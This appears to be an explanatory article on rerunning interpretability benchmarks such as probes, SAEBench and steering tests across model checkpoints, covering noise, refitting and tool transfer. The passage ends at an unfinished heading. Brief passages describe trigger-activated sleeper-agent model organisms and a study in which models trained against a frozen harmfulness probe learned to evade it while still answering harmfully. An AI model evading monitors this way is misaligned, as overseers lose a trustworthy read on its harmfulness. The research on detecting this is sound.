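# Interpretability benchmarks that could be rerun on every released model checkpoint

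## What does it mean to repeat an interpretability benchmark on every checkpoint?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Developers design a language model's training procedure, but they do not specify what the model learns from it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers have therefore built tools for reading, altering and explaining a model's internal computations. An interpretability benchmark is a standard test of these tools, with fixed tasks and scoring.

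Developers release models as checkpoints, which are saved sets of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Repeating an interpretability benchmark on every checkpoint means running the same test on each release and treating a change in the score as a change in the model. This is safe only if nothing else changed between the two runs, but in interpretability something other than the model usually changes too.

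### Basic concepts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, processes the question "How can I kill a Python process?", the token "kill" has an activation of 4,096 numbers at every layer. Most of the tools described here work on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

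A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, for example "How can I kill a person?" from the Python question above. The probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation and $w$ and $b$ are learned during training. The metric is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Llama-3.1-8B the probe reached 0.908.

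Probes need labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these networks, give the standard form:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

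The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero, which leaves a long list $h$ that is mostly zeros. Each entry of $h$ is a latent. One latent might be active on tokens that begin with the letter S and inactive on nearly everything else. The second line is the decoder, which approximately reconstructs the activation from $h$. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$, which penalises bad reconstructions and the use of many latents at once.

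Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest version adds a vector: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$, where $h$ now stands for the model's own activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering and detecting concepts, uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Subtracting the average activation on unrelated text from the average on text about the bridge gives a $w$ that should push the model to mention the bridge in its answers.

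A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) traces one in the researchers' own small model, which writes children's stories. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers set all but eleven of its roughly 41,000 neurons to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability. Setting only those eleven to zero left 20% of the original probability.

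A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they can test detection tools on it. Tsatsos describes the "sleeper agents" of MacDiarmid and colleagues, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then act harmfully. In an auditing game, an investigator tries to identify a model organism's planted behaviour without being told what it is.

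### Why the question arises

Developers often change how they train models, and some changes could make a model harder to study without noticeably affecting its outputs. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods, which teach a model to favor some responses over others, to three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They then trained new probes on each resulting model to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made this distinction easier for the probes to detect, while DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three model families.

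DPO raised the average score on a standard conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 6.45 for the Llama model and from 7.35 to 7.39 for the Qwen model. Someone who tracked only the outputs would have seen two models that were as good as before or slightly better, and would have missed that their preferences had become harder to read. The models are small and the study did not causally test which components matter, so it does not establish that the same happens in a large commercial model.

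Training choices can also make a model easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues compared their story model, which allows only eight neurons per layer to be active at a time, with an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use only the description to pick out the texts that activate that neuron. Accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for the ordinary one, where chance is 0.5. These two models differ far more than consecutive releases of a commercial model usually do, but the result shows that an interpretability score can reveal a difference between models that prediction error does not.

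At least one team has taken repeated measurements of this kind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) introduces Steerling-8B, a model built so that human-readable concepts account for much of its output. The paper reports known concept alignment scores of 3.730, 3.770 and 3.810 at three stages of training. It describes the reason for the improvement after post-training as unclear, since that stage only aimed to preserve interpretability. Nobody can tell whether an increase of 0.04 is large without knowing how much the score varies when the model stays the same.

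### A score has five inputs

It helps to write a benchmark score as a function:

$$s = f(M, D, T, J, C)$$

- $M$ is the checkpoint.
- $D$ is the data, meaning the prompts, labels and lists of concepts.
- $T$ is the tool, such as a probe, an SAE or a steering vector.
- $J$ is the judge. In some benchmarks this is a formula, in others an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs.
- $C$ is everything else that somebody has to choose: the layer, the token position, the steering strength, the random seed.

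Suppose that a developer scores an old checkpoint $M_1$ on data $D_1$, then a new checkpoint $M_2$ on updated data $D_2$, with the other inputs unchanged. The difference between the two scores splits into two parts:

$$f(M_2, D_2) - f(M_1, D_1) = [f(M_2, D_1) - f(M_1, D_1)] + [f(M_2, D_2) - f(M_2, D_1)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new checkpoint, and the second is the effect of the new data. Subtracting one published score from the other gives only the sum of these effects. Changing the judge, tool or settings causes the same problem, so a change in score can be attributed to the checkpoint only when the data, judge, tool and settings all stay the same.

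These other inputs can change scores substantially. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied scores for how well a language model can explain SAE latents. The choice of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation together affected the scores more than the SAE's design did. Results also depend on the tool. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), changing how SAE features were labelled was enough to bring SAE steering level with a fine-tuning baseline from AxBench that had been far ahead.

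Sometimes the data depend on the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues use the model under study to generate their examples of text without the target concept, so a new checkpoint changes part of the data unless the benchmark reuses the old responses.

The tool causes the most trouble, because most tools are built from a particular checkpoint's activations. A probe's weights only mean something in relation to the numbers it was trained on. For a new checkpoint, researchers usually have to build the tool again by the same recipe, which is called refitting. If $R$ is the recipe, the score becomes

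$$s = f(M, D, R(M), J, C)$$

and the checkpoint now enters twice. What a frozen benchmark can hold fixed is the recipe: the training data for the tool, its size, the number of training steps, the rule for choosing a layer. The tool itself changes with every release.

### Three ways to rerun a benchmark

The first option is to refit the tool on each checkpoint, using the same data and recipe. The score then measures how much information that recipe can extract from the checkpoint. If the score falls, the information may have become harder to reach, or the recipe may suit the new checkpoint less well, for instance because a learning rate that worked on the old activations works badly on the new ones.

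Another option is to carry the old tool over unchanged. The score then measures whether the new checkpoint still keeps the information where the old tool can read it. This is useful to a company that monitors its models with probes and would rather not rebuild them at every release, but it is a different quantity from the score of a refitted tool. Tsatsos measured both on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning written by a stronger model. The original probe scored 0.908 on the original model and 0.897 on the successor, where a refitted probe scored 0.930. Harmful requests therefore appear to have become slightly harder to recognise if the old probe is reused, but easier if it is refitted. The drop is within the margin of error, but refitting improved the score on all eight successor models that Tsatsos tested.

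Training can make the two measurements differ much more. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to lower the reading of a harmfulness probe. When they left the probe unchanged throughout training, the models learned to evade it while still giving harmful answers. New probes could still detect the harmfulness. Anyone who reused the old probe would have wrongly concluded either that the model had become harmless or that probes could no longer detect its harmfulness.

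Tools carried over from one checkpoint or model to another also differ in how well they keep working. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) covers probes that predict how well a model will do on other benchmarks. One type, trained on an early checkpoint, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the last one, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. Steering vectors lost more in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), where vectors taken from a related model gave base models 28% to 74% of the improvement that their own vectors gave. A low score from a carried-over tool can therefore result from a tool that transfers poorly as easily as from a change in the model.

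A benchmark's result can also depend on which token positions the tool reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes fitted before post-training worked almost as well after it when they read the tokens of the text itself. At the last position, where the answer forms, probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families, even when they were fitted separately to each checkpoint.

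A tool fitted to one model often cannot be reused on another. A probe with 4,096 weights does not fit a model whose activations have 5,120 numbers. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) explores ways to translate probes between different models using unlabelled text, but notes that switching to another vendor, size or architecture typically requires new labels. Reuse mostly suits releases that share a base model, so refitting is the realistic choice for a release built from scratch.

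Auditing games can also keep the targets fixed and change only the investigator. For example, a developer could keep ten old model organisms and use each newly released model as an investigator agent, a language model that plays the investigator. If one release identifies four of the ten planted behaviours and the next identifies seven, the newer model is the better auditor. This result doesn't show how easy the newer model would be to audit, because nobody examined its internals. In the notation above, the new checkpoint has moved from $M$ into $T$.

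To measure how easy the new checkpoint itself is to interpret, the developer would have to train the same behaviours into it and use the same investigator to look for them. The result could then depend on the training method as well as the checkpoint, since *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the method used to train a model organism strongly affects how easy it is to interpret.

### Ranking methods and tracking models

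The existing benchmarks were designed to compare methods. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests whether new methods are real improvements on old ones. Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs, mostly on one layer in each of two small models, and Wu and colleagues compared steering and detection methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. All of them vary $T$ while holding $M$ fixed, which is the reverse of tracking.

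The difference matters because some errors distort a time series but not a ranking. A judge that scores every method too high by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but if it starts giving higher scores for the same work between two reports, the model appears to have improved.

A score that is scaled by the model's own errors can change between checkpoints even when the SAE adds the same amount of error. SAEBench includes one such score, "loss recovered", defined as $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$. Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $H^*$ is the error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the error when zeros replace it. With hypothetical values of $H_{\text{orig}} = 3.0$, $H^* = 3.2$ and $H_0 = 10$, the score is 0.971. If a new checkpoint differs only in that $H_0$ is 12, the score rises to 0.978, although the SAE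 still increases the error by 0.2. This problem doesn't arise when comparing SAEs on one model, because they all share the same $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_0$.

None of this rules out using these benchmarks for tracking. It does mean that a good record at ranking methods is not enough, and that each benchmark has to face some further questions:

- Can it be frozen? Someone must be able to keep the data, judge, settings and recipe unchanged for years. That is harder when the judge is a commercial model that its owner may retire.
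- Is it steady? Two runs on the same checkpoint should give nearly the same score. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability can only serve as evaluation if its claims are reproducible, and also falsifiable and predictive.
- Is it valid? A higher score should mean that researchers can learn more about the model. When Tsatsos moved to a second set of prompts, the Llama probe scored 0.669, while a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts scored 0.640. Most of what that probe picked up was available without opening the model.
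- Is it affordable? Karvonen and colleagues wanted their tests to finish within one to two hours per SAE, but somebody has to train the SAE first. The researchers behind *The Model Organism Lottery* limited their SAE analysis to models based on one small version of Gemma 3, because ready-made SAEs exist for few models.
- Can it be gamed? Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set and warn that repeated study of the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". A benchmark that returns with every release gives people many more chances to do that.

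## Can SAEBench show a change from one checkpoint to the next?

SAEBench scores SAEs, so a checkpoint affects the results only indirectly. The SAE is trained on the checkpoint's activations, and some of the tests also use the model's predictions. A lower score after a release could come from the model, the new SAE or chance, and telling these apart requires some knowledge of how each test works.

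### The eight tests

The simplest test measures reconstruction. It replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's approximation and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. Karvonen and colleagues report the result as loss recovered, the ratio described earlier, together with L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Many of the other scores vary with L0, so a fair comparison needs SAEs with similar L0.

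Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. To tell French text from other text, the benchmark runs 4,000 examples through the SAE and averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each text. It picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between French and other texts, trains a probe on only those latents' averages, and measures the probe's accuracy on 1,000 new texts. The suite repeats this for 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics, with $k$ set to 1, 2 and 5.

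Automated interpretation uses GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of what the latent responds to. It then receives the description with 14 new passages, ten random and four that activate the latent, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 latents. Always answering "no" would be right for about ten of the 14 passages, or 0.71, so a score near that level is little evidence that the descriptions are useful.

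The absorption test looks for a known fault of SAEs. Training rewards an SAE for using few latents, so a latent for words that begin with S may stay inactive on "short" if another latent for "short" already carries that information. The benchmark first trains a probe on the model's own activations to find a direction for each first letter. Then it finds the SAE's main latents for the letter and computes how much of the letter information comes from other latents instead:

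$$\text{absorption} = \frac{P_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{main}}}$$

Here $P$ is the contribution of a group of latents along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, absorption on that token is 0.75. The published score is one minus the average absorption, so a higher score is better.

The unlearning test tries to remove dangerous biology knowledge from the model. It selects latents that are often active on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to a negative value whenever they activate. It tries 16 combinations of settings, rejects those that noticeably worsen answers on other subjects, and keeps the lowest accuracy on biology questions among the rest. It counts only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, so each checkpoint gets its own set of questions.

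Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts in separate latents. The benchmark trains a classifier to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses, but all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier therefore learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The benchmark finds the $N$ latents that contribute most to recognising gender, sets them to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is

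$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{direct}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after this change, and $a_{\text{direct}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that learned profession directly. With hypothetical values of 0.65, 0.74 and 0.95, respectively, the score is 0.30. If a new checkpoint lowers only $a_{\text{direct}}$, to 0.90, the score rises to 0.36, although the SAE removes no more bias than before.

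Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes. The benchmark trains one probe for each of five professions, including dentist and architect. It zeroes the $N$ latents that matter most to the dentist probe, then subtracts the other probes' average accuracy loss from the dentist probe's. If the dentist probe loses 12 percentage points and the others lose an average of 2, the result is 0.10. The score is the average of this difference over all the professions.

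RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit one fact without changing related facts. For example, the benchmark copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", and the model continues the text. With a good SAE, the continuation places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The cause score measures how often the intended edit works, the isolation score measures how often other facts stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. The benchmark uses only the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, so a new checkpoint may be tested on different prompts.

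Before SAEBench, most researchers compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that improving on this measure does not reliably improve results on the practical tests. Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns several nested dictionaries at once, so that the smallest also has to work on its own. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives, but at the usual levels of L0 it scored highest on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* likewise reports that newer designs improved reconstruction without improving probes under difficult conditions. A developer who tracked only reconstruction could therefore miss changes in how well SAEs perform the tasks people want them for.

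### The suite itself has changed

SAEBench is the name of several sets of tests. Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025. The beta listed eight evaluations, though RAVEL was still under development. It came with ready-made SAEs, each trained on 200 million tokens, for two layers of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and three layers of Gemma-2-2B. Version 1.0 replaced them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, for one layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma-2-2B.

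Standard SAEs showed less absorption than newer designs in the SAEBench beta, but the most absorption in version 1.0. Between the two releases, Karvonen and colleagues improved their training recipe for standard SAEs and loosened the rule for when a latent counts as absorbing. They believe the beta result came from a large number of dead latents, which never activate. Gemma-2-2B had not changed, so anyone who read the two releases as a time series would have wrongly concluded that the model had changed a lot.

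The current *SAE Bench* package still gives the number of evaluations as eight but lists nine. The extra one, sae-probes, was added after publication. It comes from the code for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and is also available separately as the *SAE Probes Benchmark*. It works like sparse probing, but on 113 tasks instead of 35. It also chooses the strength of a penalty on the probe's weights by cross-validation, which means testing several strengths on data held back from training.

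The developers keep a branch of the code that pins every software dependency to one version and reproduces the paper's results. This is a good starting point for a frozen benchmark, although it predates sae-probes. But old software tends to stop working with new models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, had to patch the RAVEL test because it crashed with a recent version of a standard library for loading models. A new checkpoint with a new architecture may need that newer version.

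### A new checkpoint needs an SAE

The cleanest way to score a new checkpoint is to train new SAEs on it. The SAEBench recipe uses 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and gives every SAE the same data in the same order. Chanin reports that training an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with one H100 (a data-centre GPU) takes about three hours for 300 million tokens and twelve hours for 1.5 billion. At those rates, the SAEBench recipe would take four to five hours per SAE.

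One SAE per checkpoint is not enough, because Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across a range of L0 values. Their suite has six SAEs for each design and dictionary size. Six SAEs on one layer would take 24 to 30 GPU-hours, and three training seeds for each would bring this to 72 to 90. That is little compute for a developer, but Gemma-2-2B is a small model. Larger models need more compute because the model has to be run on every training token to obtain its activations.

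Preparing to run SAEBench, which includes computing activations and training probes, takes 177 minutes on a consumer GPU. Running the tests then takes another 115 minutes per SAE. A researcher can reuse the preparation for many SAEs on one model, but has to repeat it for each new checkpoint.

Starting from an existing SAE may reduce the training needed for each checkpoint. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) mapped SAEs from a small model to a larger one and used them as a starting point, which can halve the training needed. The drawback for repeated reports is that if the SAE for each release starts from the previous release's SAE, its score depends on all the earlier SAEs as well as on the new checkpoint.

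### Old SAEs often fit related checkpoints

The other option is to reuse an old SAE, which often works when the new checkpoint is a further-trained version of the old one. *Gemma Scope* (2024) introduced SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, most of them trained on base models, which have not gone through post-training. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the base-model SAEs increased prediction error only slightly more than SAEs trained on that version. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), one Gemma Scope SAE added 0.863 to the prediction error of the base Gemma 2 2B model and 0.886 to that of the chat model, a difference of less than 3%.

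Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, also seems to leave much of an SAE's dictionary usable. *SAEPO* (2026) ran the same maths and code texts through a small Qwen model before and after such training, using the same frozen SAE both times. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active latents were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

Transfer sometimes fails. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs transferred on Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model but not on the first-generation Gemma 2B. Even where they transferred, the SAEs failed on unusually large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and which the researchers had to exclude from much of their analysis. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token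 after another. SAEs from its base version worked on the instruction-tuned version at all but the deepest of the six layers tested.

An old SAE can also fit two checkpoints of the same size very differently, depending on how the model was changed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested official SAEs on models after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to save computation. On Gemma 3 1B, the share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct was 0.011 before pruning. Pruning half the weights raised it to 0.024 with one method and to 0.077 with another. The second method also reduced the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5.

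An SAE trained on one checkpoint is least likely to work on another when a long stretch of pretraining separates them. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE fitted to the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M failed on early checkpoints. That study applied SAEs to the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token predictions, so its result may not hold for SAEs trained on activations.

Most of these studies measured reconstruction, and *SAEPO* also counted active latents. According to SAEBench's main finding, good results on such measures do not guarantee good results on RAVEL or sparse probing. A developer who reuses an SAE on another checkpoint would still have to check whether its scores on those two tests hold there.

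*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a single frozen SAE, trained on pooled activations from a base model and all its later checkpoints, so each latent stands for the same direction at every checkpoint. This works well for studying a finished training run. To score a future release, somebody would have to either retrain the SAE with the new activations, which changes all the old scores, or apply the frozen SAE to a checkpoint it was not trained on.

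### Scores from different models may not be comparable

Karvonen and colleagues compared two checkpoints of Pythia-1B in one experiment, training SAEs on the model with its initial random weights and on the finished model. SAEs from the finished model did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on automated interpretation. On TPP, the SAEs from the random model scored higher.

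They explain that TPP measures changes in probe accuracy, and probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. They add that SAEBench is meant for comparing SAEs on one model and that comparisons across models can mislead. Two releases of a commercial model differ far less than a random model and a trained one, so the problem would be smaller in practice. Still, a score that is higher for a random model than for a trained one is a poor guide to whether a new release is easier to interpret.

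Simple probes that read activations directly were right 84% of the time even on the random model, which had no training, compared with 94% on the finished model. The words of the text evidently provide much of what these probes need, so even a large loss of knowledge might change such a score by only a few points.

### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its metrics, including sae-probes. He left out absorption, which he regards as a test for one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model. For the first part of the audit, he ran each test five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The spread of a test's five scores is its reseed noise.

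Chanin turned this spread into a minimum reliable difference. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so he used the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for that uncertainty:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 2.78 \cdot 1.41\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

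Two scores of equally good SAEs should differ by more than this only 5% of the time.

A drop of 0.03 between two checkpoints would count as a real change on sae-probes with $k = 5$, where the standard deviation is 0.002 and the threshold is therefore about 0.008. The same drop could easily be noise on SCR with the top 500 latents set to zero, where the standard deviation is 0.022 and the threshold is 0.086. The table gives Chanin's figures for these and several other scores.

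| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference | Does a drop of 0.03 count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 | Yes |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 | Yes |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 | Yes |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 | No |
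| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 | No |
| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 | No |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 | No |

On SCR with the top 10 latents, even a fall of 17% from the mean would be just too small to count as a change. For TPP with the top 50, the threshold is almost as large as the score. RAVEL's disentanglement score varies little, but the cause and isolation scores it averages have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Their errors must largely cancel out in the average, so either score alone would be much noisier.

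More runs make smaller differences detectable. With $S$ runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

He reports roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five, but the formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. By that formula, detecting a drop of 0.03 on SCR with the top 500 latents would take six runs per checkpoint.

The thresholds in the table apply only to one SAE on one model. Chanin says the noise varies by up to about a factor of two between the four SAEs he tested, but some of his figures differ by much more. For SCR with the top 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on GPT-2 small. A drop of 0.03 would just exceed the threshold of about 0.028 for the Llama SAE, but would be far below the threshold of about 0.24 for the GPT-2 SAE. A developer would have to measure the noise again for each new checkpoint.

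Testing many scores also produces false alarms. Someone who tests 34 scores at the 5% significance level can expect one or two to cross the threshold at each release even if nothing has changed.

### Refitting adds more noise

Chanin's five runs all used the same SAE. If a developer trains a new SAE for each checkpoint, the random seed of that training also affects the score. The variance of the difference between two checkpoints is then

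$$\text{Var}(\Delta) = 2\,(\sigma^2_{\text{eval}} + \sigma^2_{\text{train}})$$

where $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is the reseed noise and $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the spread between SAEs that differ only in their training seed. A threshold based on $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ alone is too low. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ for sae-probes were 0.01 (a hypothetical value), the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0102. With five refits to estimate it, the threshold would be 0.040 instead of 0.008, and the drop of 0.03 would no longer count.

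Chanin's results suggest that training noise can be large. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, using three seeds for each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He then divided the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuations between snapshots of the same training run. Seeds accounted for 71% of the variation in sparse probing with $k = 1$, 45% in SCR with the top 10, and only 9% in sae-probes with $k = 5$. These shares depend on which SAEs he compared, so they cannot simply be converted into a new threshold, and three seeds give imprecise estimates.

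Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished the four variants. They were four measures of reconstruction and related basic properties, sae-probes with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, and RAVEL disentanglement. SAEs for two consecutive releases may also be very similar, and most SAEBench scores would then fail to distinguish them.

The latents change even more than the scores. Chanin cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, who found that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can share as few as about 30% of their features. A developer who refitted an SAE on an unchanged checkpoint could therefore find that most of the old latents had disappeared. If a "deception" latent is missing after refitting, that is only weak evidence that the model has stopped representing deception.

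If a developer reuses an SAE on the next checkpoint without retraining it, training noise doesn't affect the comparison, so the thresholds in the table apply more directly. The score can still drop because the SAE transfers poorly to the new checkpoint.

### SCR and TPP can fall as an SAE improves

A useful score should usually rise while an SAE trains. Chanin tested this on four SAEs with clearly different designs, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and scored 28 snapshots of each, including one taken before training. Scores for reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement all improved.

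TPP fell during training for all four SAEs whenever the test zeroed 50 or more latents. SCR fell for all four with the top 500 latents, and for two of them with the top 10, the setting Chanin treats as standard. So if a new checkpoint's activations are easier to learn, refitting with the same recipe produces a better-trained SAE, but its SCR or TPP score may be lower.

### What synthetic data adds

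Low noise does not make a score valid, since a test can give the same wrong answer every time. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin turned to *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activations from features that researchers choose themselves. Each activation is a sum of a few active features:

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant offset. The version Chanin used has 16,384 features. Some of them form hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as "dog" implies "animal". The SAE is trained only on $x$, and researchers can compare the directions it learns with the true ones after training.

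Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three tests. He measured how closely each test's ranking of the SAEs matched their ranking by actual recovery of the true directions, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none, and −1 is the reverse order. For tasks about features the SAEs could be expected to learn, sparse probing with $k = 16$ scored between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of task. TPP with the top 10 scored −0.03. SCR scored 0.65 with the top 10 but −0.64 with the top 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse there. Even with the top 10, SCR ranked an artificial SAE that perfectly represented the features it covered below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

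On the simplest sparse probing tasks with $k = 16$, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their recovery of the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With scores this close to the maximum, the benchmark could miss a real improvement between checkpoints.

Chanin also changed the synthetic model, which is roughly comparable to moving to a different checkpoint. Agreement between SCR and true quality was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, but −0.10 when features were active 1.5 times as often. Each variant had only five trained SAEs and one seed, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But if the same happens in real models, a higher SCR score could indicate a better SAE on one checkpoint and be unrelated to SAE quality on the next.

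SynthSAEBench cannot score a real checkpoint because it contains no language model $M$, so its results would be the same whatever a developer had released. It also cannot test RAVEL or automated interpretation, which need real text and real facts. It is best used before freezing, to check that a training recipe can recover known features and that a metric scores it higher when it does. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since real activations may not be sums of features in the way the synthetic ones are.

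### Random baselines

A trained SAE should also score higher than one with random features, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Chanin cites a second 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports that random-feature baselines match trained SAEs on automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing. If so, these scores are weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

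Chanin's own random SAE, which had as many active latents as the real one, did clearly worse on all six tests. Random baselines can be built in many ways, which may explain the difference. His baseline still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, where the real SAE scored 0.881. A drop of 0.03 would be about a fifth of that gap.

He also shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent pointed in the wrong direction when the SAE rebuilt an activation. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation hardly changed, because these tests use only the encoder. They can show that researchers can read a concept from the latents, but not that changing the latents would change the model as expected. The RAVEL disentanglement score, however, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

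### Automated interpretation depends on the examples

Automated interpretation looks steady in Chanin's figures, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Van der Ben and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion because they changed more than the seed and examined individual latents. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is near 1 when each latent keeps its score as the procedure changes, and near 0 when scores are mostly unrelated from one run to the next.

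The test closest to the one in SAEBench was the steadiest of the four studied. On Apertus-8B, an open model, its intraclass correlation was 0.846 when a different language model wrote the descriptions, but 0.071 when only the random draw of example texts changed. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another little or no more than chance would produce.

Averages were much more stable. On Pythia-160M, the average score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. That spread of 0.033 is still about twice Chanin's minimum reliable difference of 0.016, although the two studies calculated their scores somewhat differently. A frozen benchmark could therefore report the average over many latents if its texts never changed, but a list of the "most interpretable" latents would be little use for comparing releases.

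The judge, GPT-4o mini, is harder to keep fixed because OpenAI may retire it. A team repeating the test for years would do better to choose a judge whose weights it can store, and to rescore an old SAE with every report to check that the procedure still gives the same result.

### Which metrics could be frozen

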